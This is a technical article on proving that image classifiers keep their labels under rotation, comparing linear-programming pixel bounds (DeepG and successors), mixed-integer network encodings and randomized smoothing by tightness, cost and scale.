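# Certifying rotation robustness by linear and mixed-integer programming or by randomized smoothing: tightness, cost and scale

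## What it means to certify a classifier against rotation

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes a picture, computes a score for every label in a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. A photographed ship is still a ship when the camera tilts by five degrees, so people expect the label to stay the same, but it often changes. Certifying a classifier against rotation means proving that a given picture keeps its label when rotated by any angle in a chosen interval (the rotation range, for example ±30°). Such proofs matter most where a wrong label can hurt somebody. For example, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, want them for networks that detect the runway during landing.

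Most of the research uses four public datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which are usually fed to networks at 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels.

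### How easily a rotation fools a network

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated test images to 31 evenly spaced angles between −30° and 30°, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle. By this measure, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks fell from 99.3% to 71.0% on MNIST, from 92.6% to 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 45.0% on ImageNet. Random angles reduced accuracy much less (to 75.4% on CIFAR-10), so many of the images that fail this test are misclassified at only a minority of angles, and an attacker has to search for those angles.

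Engstrom and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained networks on the bordered pictures. Accuracy under the same attack was even lower, at 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.8% on ImageNet. Training on randomly rotated pictures helped a great deal on the two small datasets but hardly at all on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack rose only to 47.3%.

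Later networks show the same weakness. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, dropped from 74% to 58% at the worst angles found within ±20°. *What DINO saw* (2026) found that a quarter turn cut the vision model DINOv2's score at outlining objects from 0.762 to 0.456. This evidence is less direct, because the task is not classification and the angle is not small, but it suggests that large modern models are still sensitive to orientation.

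### How a computer rotates a picture

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, one brightness per pixel. (Colour pictures have three such grids, and each goes through the same steps.) Put the origin at the centre of the picture, with u pointing right, v pointing up and neighbouring pixels one unit apart. If software simply moved every pixel by the angle θ, most would land between grid positions and leave holes. So it works backwards. For each pixel (u, v) of the output, it computes the point of the original from which that pixel came, using the inverse rotation matrix, whose rows are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ):

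u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ

v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ

The point (u′, v′) rarely coincides with a pixel either. Bilinear interpolation gives it a value by averaging the four nearest original pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. If p(i, j) is the value of the original pixel at position (i, j), then

I(u′, v′) = Σ p(i, j) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − i|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − j|)

The sum runs over all pixels, but only those less than one unit from the sampled point in both directions have positive weight, so at most four contribute. Positions outside the frame count as black. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) uses this form, and the other work on certification uses the same one up to a change of coordinates.

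A tiny example shows what happens to a single pixel. Take a picture of five by five pixels, all black (0) except for a white (1) middle row, and follow the pixel at the right-hand end of the white bar, at (2, 0). At angle θ it comes from the point (2 cos θ, −2 sin θ). The nearest pixels of the middle row are both white, so the horizontal weights add up to one and drop out of the sum. What remains is

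value = 1 − 2 sin θ, for θ from 0° to 30°.

The pixel's value is 1 at 0°, falls to 0.65 at 10° and 0.32 at 20°, and reaches 0 at 30°. It stays at 0 from there on because all the neighbours of the traced-back point are black. Rotating the picture the other way gives the same values, so the graph is symmetric, with a sharp peak at 0°, slightly sagging sides and corners at ±30°.

Real pictures give less regular curves. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow one pixel of an MNIST digit through a rotation:

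| Angle (radians) | Angle (degrees, rounded) | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.44 |

The pixel changes very little for the first twenty degrees or so, then fades fast. As long as the traced-back point stays inside one square of four neighbouring pixels, the curve is smooth but not straight, because the formula multiplies two coordinates that each depend on sines and cosines. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that the curve can have a corner when the point crosses into the next square. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these curves, all functions of the same angle.

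### The statement to prove

Write R(x, θ) for the picture x rotated by θ, y for its correct label, and f_i for the score that the network computes for label i. A certificate for the rotation range from a to b is a proof that

f_y(R(x, θ)) − f_i(R(x, θ)) > 0 for every θ in [a, b] and every label i other than y.

The difference on the left is the margin by which the correct label beats a rival. The statement holds exactly when the smallest margin over all angles and rivals is positive, so certification becomes a minimization problem. Batten and colleagues give two reasons this problem is hard. The network's layers impose non-convex constraints, which would make it hard even if the set of input pictures were simple, and the set of rotated pictures is also highly non-convex.

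Certification does not require the exact minimum. A provable lower bound is enough if it is positive. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the network may misclassify the image at some angle or the bound may just be too low. Much of the work on certification therefore goes into raising this bound, which researchers call making the certificate tighter.

### Why trying many angles is not a proof

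Although only the angle varies, testing a few thousand angles can refute robustness but cannot prove it. A network can be right at two neighbouring test angles and wrong at some of the infinitely many angles between them. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that caused misclassification for 50 ImageNet images and found them in scattered stretches, not in one block at the ends of the range, so such errors are plausible.

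Checking a grid of angles can prove robustness if we also have a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change with the angle. If the margin is 3 at some grid angle and cannot fall by more than 2 per degree, it stays positive for anything less than 1.5 degrees on either side. It is hard to find a limit that is both valid and small enough to be useful. GeoRobust, the search tool of Wang and colleagues, uses the steepest slope among the points it has already tried. The true maximum slope may be steeper, so the percentages they report as verified are better read as good estimates than as proofs.

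Trying every angle works in one setting, when the rotation rounds each moved pixel to the nearest grid position instead of averaging four neighbours. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool, VeriVis, that uses this rule. The picture changes only at critical angles, where some pixel crosses the halfway line between two grid positions. All rotated pictures between two consecutive critical angles are identical, so one test covers them. The number of critical angles grows at most with the square of the number of pixels. For a range of ±2°, it is at most 95,496 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299 by 299.

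Covering four degrees takes a large but finite number of tests. Running them through VGG-19, one of the ImageNet networks that Pei and colleagues examined, took about twelve minutes per picture on a laptop with a graphics card. Over ten test pictures, the network Inception-v3 failed at an average of roughly 45,600 critical angles, about a fifth of the maximum number, although no angle was larger than two degrees.

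With bilinear interpolation, the four weights change with the angle, however small the change, so a range of rotations produces uncountably many images. Balunović and colleagues give this as the reason brute-force enumeration is impossible in their setting. A proof must therefore cover whole intervals of angles at once.

### Why certificates against pixel noise do not cover rotation

Most research on certification deals with a different disturbance, in which each pixel may change independently by at most a small amount ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Yang and colleagues give 4/255 and 8/255 (about 0.016 and 0.031) as typical values of ε for CIFAR-10. One might try to certify rotation with the same methods by choosing ε large enough to include the rotated pictures.

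In the five-by-five example, the pixel at the end of the bar loses 0.35 of its brightness within ten degrees and all of it within thirty. The tilted bar still looks like the same bar, but that pixel has changed as much as a pixel can. Allowing every pixel to change that much (an ε of 1) admits every possible picture of that size, including those of other classes, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Small rotations also affect pixels in real data. For MNIST digits and a range of a quarter of a degree, the upper and lower limits that Yang and colleagues computed were up to 0.124 apart for a single pixel, though some of that gap is slack in their method. The effect is greater in larger pictures because pixels far from the centre move further. One degree moves the edge of a 224-pixel-wide picture by about two pixels.

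The noise model also represents rotation poorly because it lets every pixel vary independently, whereas in a rotation all pixels follow the same angle. Training against pixel noise did not make a CIFAR-10 network more robust to rotation either. Under Engstrom and colleagues' rotation attack, the network kept 21.0% accuracy, slightly less than the ordinary network's 24.7%.

### Kinds of guarantee

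A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It is sound if it never certifies an image whose label changes at some angle in the range. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question it is given. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify an image, the user does not learn whether any angle in the range changes the label. Even a complete verifier can leave the question about rotation open if it checks a simplified set of images, because that set also contains images that no rotation produces.

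A deterministic certificate has no chance of error from sampling, while a probabilistic certificate may be wrong with a small probability that the user fixes in advance, such as one in a thousand. Yang and colleagues call probabilistic methods "inherently unsound", which is correct if one allows no error, but the user knows the chance of error and can lower it by drawing more samples.

Methods are usually compared by certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified over the whole rotation range. This is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy under rotation, while its accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. Engstrom and colleagues fooled their ordinary CIFAR-10 network on all but 24.7% of the test images, so no sound verifier could certify more than 24.7% for that network, that range and that way of rotating. If a verifier certified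 15%, we would not know whether the network is robust on the other 9.7%.

### Two families of methods

One family of methods leaves the network unchanged and encloses the set of rotated pictures in a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation. The relaxation usually gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit that is either constant or linear in the angle. The method then tries to prove that the network returns the correct label on the whole enlarged set. Both steps can use a linear program, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. The second step can also use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1, and which can represent common kinds of network exactly. Bound propagation needs less computation because it carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer without calling a solver. The certificates are deterministic,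 and the certified network runs as fast as before. The drawbacks are computing time and slack in the bounds, both of which tend to grow with the size of the network.

Randomized smoothing, the other family, certifies a new classifier built from the network. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adapted it to rotation. The original network, now called the base classifier, labels many copies of the picture, each turned by a random angle, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. A theorem converts that label's lead into a range of angles over which the winning label cannot change. The lead is estimated from samples, so the certificate is probabilistic. Smoothing could reach networks of ImageNet size because it uses only the network's answers and does not analyze its layers. However, every prediction takes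 many runs of the network, up to 10,000 according to Yang and colleagues. The theorem also assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of the angles, which is only approximately true with bilinear interpolation. The certificate does not cover the base classifier when it is deployed by itself. Cohen and colleagues did not use smoothing for their runway networks because they require deterministic guarantees.

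## Bounding every pixel of the rotated image with linear programming

Methods that leave the network unchanged start by computing pixel bounds, the lower and upper limits on each pixel's value over the rotation range. The certificate is invalid if any pixel's value falls outside its bounds at any angle in that range. If the bounds are too loose, they include so many images that are not rotations of the original that the verifier may fail to certify a robust network.

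### Constant limits and their slack

The simplest pixel bounds are two constants. Suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.26, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.29 when the picture turns by 0°, 1°, 2°, 3° and 4°. Ignoring for now the angles between whole degrees, its constant bounds are 0.20 and 0.31. These bounds allow 0.31 even at 0°, where the pixel is exactly 0.20. They also allow one pixel to take its 0° value while its neighbour takes its 4° value. With hundreds of pixels, an enormous number of pictures that mix angles this way fit between the bounds.

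In practice constant bounds are wider still, because a pixel's exact lowest and highest values are hard to compute. The quick way is interval arithmetic, which puts the whole range of angles into the rotation formula and computes a lower and an upper limit for each sine, product and sum. For the pixel at the end of the white bar in the five-by-five picture, angles from 0° to 30° put the traced-back point between 1.73 and 2 on the horizontal axis. The left-hand neighbour's weight is then between 0 and 0.27, and the right-hand neighbour's between 0.73 and 1. The two weights always add up to one, but interval arithmetic treats them separately and can only limit their sum to 1.27. The pixel's upper limit becomes 1.27, which is brighter than white.

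According to Balunović and colleagues, the core weakness of propagating bounds through the transformation is that every intermediate result adds some slack, and the final region is often too coarse for the verifier to succeed.

### Lines that follow the angle

DeepG, the system that Balunović and colleagues built, bounds each pixel by two straight lines in the angle. Write g(θ) for the value of one pixel when the picture turns by θ. DeepG looks for numbers such that

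w_low · θ + b_low ≤ g(θ) ≤ w_up · θ + b_up for every θ in the range.

All pixels share the same rotation angle θ, so the bounds preserve some of the dependence between them. DeepG also treats rotation and interpolation together as one function of θ, which avoids the slack that would accumulate if each operation were bounded separately.

The best lower line is the one with the smallest average distance to the curve above it. Finding it directly would require infinitely many constraints, one per angle. DeepG instead finds a line that doesn't exceed the curve at a finite number of angles, then lowers it as needed so that this holds at every angle.

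**Solving a small linear program.** DeepG picks N angles θ_1, …, θ_N at random, computes the pixel's value at each, and solves this LP for the lower line:

minimize (1/N) Σ [g(θ_k) − (w · θ_k + b)]

subject to w · θ_k + b ≤ g(θ_k) for k = 1, …, N.

There are only two unknowns, w and b. For the upper line the signs are reversed.

In the example, the five samples have an average angle of 2°. The average height of a line over the samples equals its height at the average angle, so the LP pushes the line as high as it can go at 2° without crossing a sample. It comes to rest on the first and last samples:

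lower line = 0.20 + 0.0225θ.

| Angle | Pixel value | Lower line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.20 | 0.2000 | 0 |
| 1° | 0.26 | 0.2225 | 0.0375 |
| 2° | 0.30 | 0.2450 | 0.0550 |
| 3° | 0.31 | 0.2675 | 0.0425 |
| 4° | 0.29 | 0.2900 | 0 |

The LP minimizes the upper line's value at 2°, which cannot go below 0.30. Several lines reach this minimum, including 0.28 + 0.01θ and 0.22 + 0.04θ, and the LP may return any of them. In every case, the area between the upper and lower lines is 0.22 (in units of brightness times degrees), half of the 0.44 between the two constants.

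So far, the lines are guaranteed to be valid only at the samples. Between two samples, the curve may dip below the lower line. To rule this out or measure the dip, DeepG needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap r(θ) = g(θ) − (w · θ + b) can change.

We can roughly estimate this limit. As the angle changes, the traced-back point moves on a circle around the centre of the picture, at a speed per radian equal to its distance from the centre. Moving one unit sideways or upwards changes the interpolated value by at most 1, the difference between black and white. A pixel at distance d from the centre can therefore change by at most about 1.4 · d per radian, and the slope of the line adds a little to that. In a corner of an MNIST picture this comes to about 27 per radian, or half the brightness scale per degree. Most pixels change far more slowly, so DeepG computes a separate limit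 for each pixel and each range of angles. It differentiates the formula automatically and bounds the derivative with interval arithmetic. Overestimation by interval arithmetic does less harm here, because an overestimated slope only makes the next step more conservative.

**Shifting the line.** Cut the range into sub-intervals with centres c_i and widths h_i, and let L_i be the Lipschitz constant on each. No point of a sub-interval is further than h_i/2 from its centre, so the gap there is at least r(c_i) − L_i · h_i/2. The smallest of these numbers,

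δ = min over i of [r(c_i) − L_i · h_i/2],

is a lower limit on the gap over the whole range. If δ is negative, moving the line down by that amount, to w · θ + b + δ, makes it valid at every angle.

Suppose the Lipschitz constant in the example is 0.05 per degree and the four degrees are divided into eight half-degree sub-intervals. The allowance is then 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The gap cannot be negative at any of the eight centres. The tightest case is the centre at 0.25°, which is 0.75° from the sample at 1°. The gap at that sample is 0.0375, and over 0.75° it can shrink by at most 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The line therefore moves down by at most 0.0125, to 0.1875 + 0.0225θ, which provably lies below the pixel's value at every angle from 0° to 4°.

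DeepG chooses the sub-intervals by branch-and-bound. It starts with the whole range and records, for each sub-interval, the largest gap that could occur in it. It repeatedly splits the sub-interval with the largest possible gap, recomputes this value for each part, and discards sub-intervals that can no longer affect the answer. Where the derivative has the same sign throughout a sub-interval, the largest gap must be at one end, so DeepG checks only the ends. The search stops when the shift is within a chosen tolerance ε of the smallest sufficient shift.

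For the MNIST pixel whose values between 6° and 40° are in the previous section's table, the LP gives the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, with φ in radians. This line is not a valid lower bound at 0°, where it equals 1.07, because no pixel is brighter than 1. The search with tolerance ε = 0.02 finds a violation of about 0.08, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.08 plus ε, to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

Balunović and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, enough samples bring the average distance between line and curve within ε of the best possible line's. Because the samples are random, this holds with high probability rather than always. A bad draw gives a looser line, but the shift still makes it sound. The theorem does not guarantee that the best line is close to the curve. If the curve bends strongly, every straight line is far from it on average.

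In practice a few samples are enough. For rotations of up to 2° either way combined with scaling of up to 5%, Balunović and colleagues varied the number of samples and the tolerance:

| Tolerance ε | Samples | Seconds to compute the bounds | Images certified | Average distance between the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.1 | 54.8% | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.2 | 96.5% | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4.9 | 97.8% | 0.006 |
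| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 46.1 | 98.2% | 0.005 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds a tenth of a second and nearly doubles the share of certified images. Tightening it further takes almost forty times as much computing and raises that share by less than two percentage points.

### DeepG against interval methods

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval propagation on small convolutional networks, with about 9,600 neurons for MNIST and 45,000 for CIFAR-10. They had trained the networks on transformed pictures and worst-case pixel noise. Both methods divided the range into the same pieces and passed their bounds to the same verifier, a bound-propagation program called DeepPoly. The researchers refined the intervals further until they took about as long to compute as DeepG's linear bounds. They also tried 100 random transformations of each picture to look for misclassifications.

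| Dataset | Transformation | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | translation by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | rotation ±5°, scaling ±5%, small changes of contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
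| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

These percentages exclude pictures that the network misclassified before any transformation. Cohen and colleagues, who reran DeepG on the same networks, count all 100 test pictures and get a certified accuracy of 86% for the MNIST rotation and 65% for the CIFAR-10 rotation. Of the 74 CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly, DeepG certified 65 and the attack fooled the network on 8, so only one remains undecided. More pictures remain undecided for the MNIST rotation, where the attack never succeeded but DeepG failed to certify an eighth of the pictures.

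Intervals do worst when a transformation has more than one parameter. In most of these cases they certify nothing at all.

DeepG differs from the older interval method in two ways. It uses lines instead of constants, and it bounds the whole transformation at once instead of operation by operation. To separate these effects, Balunović and colleagues built a third method that carries linear bounds through each addition and multiplication. It certified 14% of pictures for translation by a quarter of a pixel, 23% for scaling by 4% and 12% for shearing by 10%. The older interval method certified none in all three cases, and DeepG certified 90%, 75% and 38%. So lines help by themselves, but most of the gain comes from bounding the transformation as a whole. They did not run this test on rotation, though rotation has even more operations in which slack can build up.

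They also tested two larger CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 2°. On ResNet-Tiny, with 312,000 neurons, the verifier certified 91.1% of pictures with DeepG's lines and 1.3% with intervals. On ResNet-18, with 558,000 neurons, it certified 82.2% with DeepG's lines and 77.8% with intervals. Intervals did so well on ResNet-18 because its training had already prepared it for interval-like bounds. That training also greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy, which was 40.2%, compared with 83.8% for ResNet-Tiny.

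### Rotation as extra network layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents Semantify-NN, a tool that writes the rotation as layers placed in front of the network. The enlarged network's only input is the angle, so any verifier that handles small changes to a network's input can be applied to it. The approach is attractive because it avoids a separate bounding step, with its LP and Lipschitz search, and works the same way for changes of hue, saturation or brightness.

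For rotation, the added layers compute how much each original pixel contributes to each pixel of the rotated picture. Mohapatra and colleagues use a slightly different interpolation from the bilinear one. If s is the straight-line distance between an original pixel and the traced-back point, the weight of that pixel is

max(0, 1 − s) divided by the sum of max(0, 1 − s) over all original pixels.

As a function of the angle, this weight is zero except within the few degrees in which the traced-back point passes that pixel, where it rises to as much as 1 and falls back to zero. The verifier has to enclose this spike between two straight lines. The upper line must pass above the peak, so it lies far above zero over most of the range, where the weight is zero. The same happens for every original pixel along the path, and bounding the weights separately ignores that they add up to one. DeepG instead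 encloses the finished pixel value, which usually changes much less than the weights used to compute it. On a white stretch of a digit, for example, the weights shift from pixel to pixel while the value stays at 1.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that even over a 2° range, the function was too curved for useful linear bounds. Good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would have required splitting the range into about 40,000 pieces and running the verifier on each. To reduce this work, they use a method they call implicit splitting. They divide the range into many parts, compute the interval in which each neuron's input can lie for each part, and merge each neuron's intervals by taking the lowest and highest limits. The verifier then builds one set of linear bounds from the merged intervals, so it performs the most computationally demanding steps only once. Implicit splitting can be combined with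 ordinary angle splitting, where each piece gets its own certificate.

The table gives the average angle up to which they certified test images and the average angle at which a grid search first found a misclassification.

| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit parts | Pieces of 0.5° with 100 implicit parts each | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer fully connected | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
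| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.17° | 0.65° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.7° | 30.8° |

Without splitting, the CIFAR-10 certificate covers less than a hundredth of a degree. With both kinds of splitting, the MNIST certificates come close to the limit set by the attack, but the CIFAR-10 certificates reach only a third of it. These angles can't be compared directly with DeepG's percentages, partly because Mohapatra and colleagues tested against randomly chosen wrong labels. Later researchers also criticize the basic encoding. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes the bounds from propagation through such layers as often loose or uninformative, and Cohen and colleagues attribute the looseness to approximating each sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value separately.

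Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of pictures in one run, it in effect certifies every weighted average of those pictures too. This limits DeepG as much as their own tool. They show two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. If a network labels that average as an 8, as a good one should, no single run can certify both copies as a 3, however tight the pixel bounds are. The verifier therefore has to divide wide ranges of rotation.

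### Two lines on one side

Using more than one line per side can tighten the enclosure further within a single run, because one line per side is rarely the tightest enclosure that linear constraints allow. In the example, 0.28 + 0.01θ and 0.22 + 0.04θ are both valid upper lines at the samples, and the second is lower until they cross at 2°. Requiring the pixel to stay below both lines cuts the enclosed area from 0.22 to 0.16.

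This is the construction of Batten and colleagues. Their piecewise linear bounds have the form

max over j of (w_j · θ + b_j) ≤ g(θ) ≤ min over j of (w′_j · θ + b′_j),

with q lines on a side. The enclosed set stays convex, since each line is just one more linear constraint, and a verifier that accepts such constraints can use it directly. A second lower line would not help in the example. The curve bulges upwards, and the maximum of several lines can only bend the other way.

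Choosing q lines jointly is hard because which line is tightest at a given angle depends on all the others. Batten and colleagues instead divide the range of angles into q parts in advance and solve one LP for each part. Each LP minimizes the gap over only the samples in its part, but keeps the line on the right side of every sample in the whole range. Without that constraint, a line fitted to one part could cut off true values in another. This procedure gives the jointly best lines if the division is suitable, but a suitable division isn't known beforehand. They use q = 2 throughout. To choose the division, they first compute ordinary single lines, then split the range where the curve is furthest from the line on the opposite side. In the example, the curve is furthest above the lower line at 2°, which is where the two upper lines given earlier meet.

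The lines then need a shift, as in DeepG. The gap between the pixel value and a piecewise-linear bound has an extra corner where the bound switches lines. Only one line is active on each part, so Batten and colleagues run the Lipschitz search on each part separately. The slope of the interpolation can also jump at the border between squares of four pixels, so they compute it separately in every square that the traced-back point crosses and take the extremes.

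The area this saves depends on the shape of the curve. In their measurements on rotation, with two pieces and a tolerance of 0.01, the relative saving over single lines grew with the angle up to 15°. For scaling, it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined. The bounds work best on a curve that rises and falls once with a sharp corner between. If a curve has many peaks and troughs, the two lines have to bound all of them and end up almost parallel, so the advantage over one line shrinks. More pieces would help up to a point, because as q grows, the bounds approach the convex hull of the pixel's curve, the smallest convex set that contains it.

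*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) measures a further refinement. Batten's version bends only one of a pixel's two bounds, whereas this one can bend both. The extra bend reduced the area between the bounds by about 1% or less for a rotation of 5°, and by 6% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10 for 20°. Widening the range from 5° to 20° had a much larger effect, multiplying the area by ten on MNIST and by almost fourteen on CIFAR-10. According to Batten and colleagues, tighter pixel bounds help the verifier more than the areas suggest, because the benefit compounds from layer to layer.

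### Closed formulas in place of the solver

Cohen and colleagues' tool, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's single lines. To compute them, it replaces both the LP solver and the step-by-step search with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula uses the fact that a best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it touched none, we could raise it by half of the smallest gap, which would reduce the average gap while keeping the line below every sample. We therefore only need to find the best lower line through each sample and keep the best of these.

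A line through a given sample has only its slope left to choose. Every sample further right sets an upper limit on the slope, since a steeper line would pass above it, and every sample further left sets a lower limit. The average gap changes at a constant rate with the slope, so the best choice is always one of these limits. If the chosen sample lies to the left of the average angle, the steepest allowed slope is best, because it raises the line at the average angle. If it lies to the right, the smallest allowed slope is best. (The formula printed in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round.)

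In the example, the slopes from the sample at 0° to the other four are 0.06, 0.05, 0.037 and 0.0225. The smallest is the upper limit on the line's slope and gives 0.20 + 0.0225θ, the same line that the LP found. A line through the sample at 2° would need a slope of at most −0.005 because of the samples to its right and at least 0.05 because of those to its left, so no valid line passes through it. The samples at 1° and 3° fail in the same way, and the sample at 4° gives the line already found. These five short, independent calculations replace the LP. Cohen and colleagues conclude that both methods return the same line. However, when several lines tie, as the upper ones do here, the methods may return different lines with the same average gap.

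For the shift, Super-DeepG gives up choosing sub-intervals one after another. It cuts the range into N equal parts from the start and applies the shift formula to all of them in one pass. If L is the Lipschitz constant and the range has width H, the allowance is no larger than ε as soon as

N ≥ L · H / (2ε).

With L = 0.05 per degree, H = 4° and ε = 0.0125, this gives N = 8, the number of sub-intervals in the example. The single pass does unnecessary work on parts where the line is obviously safe, which DeepG's search would have dropped early. But the parts are independent, and a graphics card handles thousands of independent calculations about as easily as one. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the new version certified at least as many pictures as DeepG and ran up to 526 times as fast.

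The Lipschitz constant is the only part of the method that Cohen and colleagues left unchanged, and they compute it with Batten and colleagues' code. An underestimate could leave a line too high and make the certificate unsound. Durand and colleagues reimplemented Batten's method, adding angles that the original had omitted from its search for the steepest slope and correcting the gradients for a half-pixel offset. They present these changes as gains in accuracy, not as the repair of a known false certificate. Still, a deterministic guarantee holds only if the code is correct, and a mistake is easiest to overlook in the code that computes this constant.

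### What the bounds cost

For each piece of the range, DeepG solves two LPs and runs two searches for each colour channel of each pixel. This requires 1,568 LPs for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 300,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) thought that this "seems extremely expensive" and asked whether a rougher shift combined with more pieces would take less computation. The reviewer dropped the objection after learning how much longer the verifier takes than computing the bounds. In the ResNet experiments of Balunović and colleagues, computing the bounds took 25 seconds per picture on average, while the verifier took 528 seconds on the smaller network and 1,652 on the larger.

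The time spent computing bounds matters more once the verifier runs fast on a graphics card, because DeepG's solver and search cannot run on one. Piecewise linear bounds also take longer to compute. On a laptop, Durand and colleagues measured 88 seconds per MNIST digit and 910 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture for Batten's bounds at 5°. Their own version took 7 and 99 seconds, partly because it processes pixels in parallel and divides the range from the first step, which reduces the rounds of search. At 20° the advantage was smaller, with 36 seconds against 90 on MNIST and 531 against 891 on CIFAR-10.

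Super-DeepG computes roughly P² slopes per pixel to find the lines from P samples. P can be small, since Cohen and colleagues saw no significant gain on MNIST beyond ten samples. Finding the shift takes N evaluations per pixel. To match DeepG's precision on MNIST, they used N = 14,500 for pieces of 6° with a tolerance of 0.0001, or about 11 million evaluations per piece for each side. For pieces of 1° with a tolerance of 0.001, N = 247 was enough, or about 190,000 evaluations.

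Larger pictures take more computation. Doubling the width gives four times as many pixels. It also doubles the distance of the outer pixels from the centre, so their values can change twice as fast and N has to double for the same tolerance. In the worst case, the work therefore grows with the cube of the width. It may grow more slowly for real pictures, since the steepness also depends on contrast. The largest Lipschitz constant that Cohen and colleagues found was 29 per radian on MNIST but only 22 on CIFAR-10, presumably because photographs have fewer jumps from black to white than handwritten digits.

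Adding transformation parameters increases computation much more than adding pixels. With d parameters, the line becomes a flat surface that touches d + 1 samples, and Super-DeepG tries every possible choice of them. Ten samples allow 120 choices for two parameters and 210 for three, which is trivial, but 1,000 samples would allow 166 million for two parameters. The main obstacle is computing the shift, because dividing each parameter's range into N parts produces N^d cells. If N is 250, rotation alone needs 250 evaluations per pixel, rotation with scaling needs 62,500, and adding shearing raises the number to 15.6 million. DeepG's search avoids visiting most of these cells but has to proceed one step at a time.

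## Checking the network with mixed-integer programming and with cheaper relaxations

Once every pixel has bounds, the verifier has to show that the network gives the correct label to every picture within those bounds. To do this, Batten and colleagues minimize the margin separately for each rival label. The unknowns are the angle, the pixel values and all the values inside the network. The pixel bounds link each pixel to the angle, and the layers link every later value to the pixels.

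Most networks in this research alternate weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Fully connected and convolutional layers compute the sums, which an LP can express directly. A ReLU then turns each sum x into y = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph bends at zero, and linear constraints alone cannot describe a bent line. Verification methods differ mainly in how they treat this bend.

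### One 0/1 variable per unit

Suppose that the input of one ReLU lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the unit with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l · (1 − a).

For the limits −1 and 2, the last two constraints become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. If a = 1, the constraints give y = x, with x between 0 and 2. If a = 0, they give y = 0, with x between −1 and 0. Each value of a gives one linear piece of the ReLU, and together the two pieces reproduce it exactly.

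Writing these constraints for every unit turns the whole network into a MILP. Tjeng and colleagues give a similar encoding for max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no exact encoding of this kind because their graphs are curved.

Many units need no extra variable. If the upper limit on a unit's input is zero or less, its output is always 0, and if the lower limit is zero or more, its output always equals its input. Only units whose limits lie on both sides of zero are undecided, so narrower limits make the MILP smaller. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits by interval arithmetic, then solve LPs for tighter limits only for the units that are still undecided.

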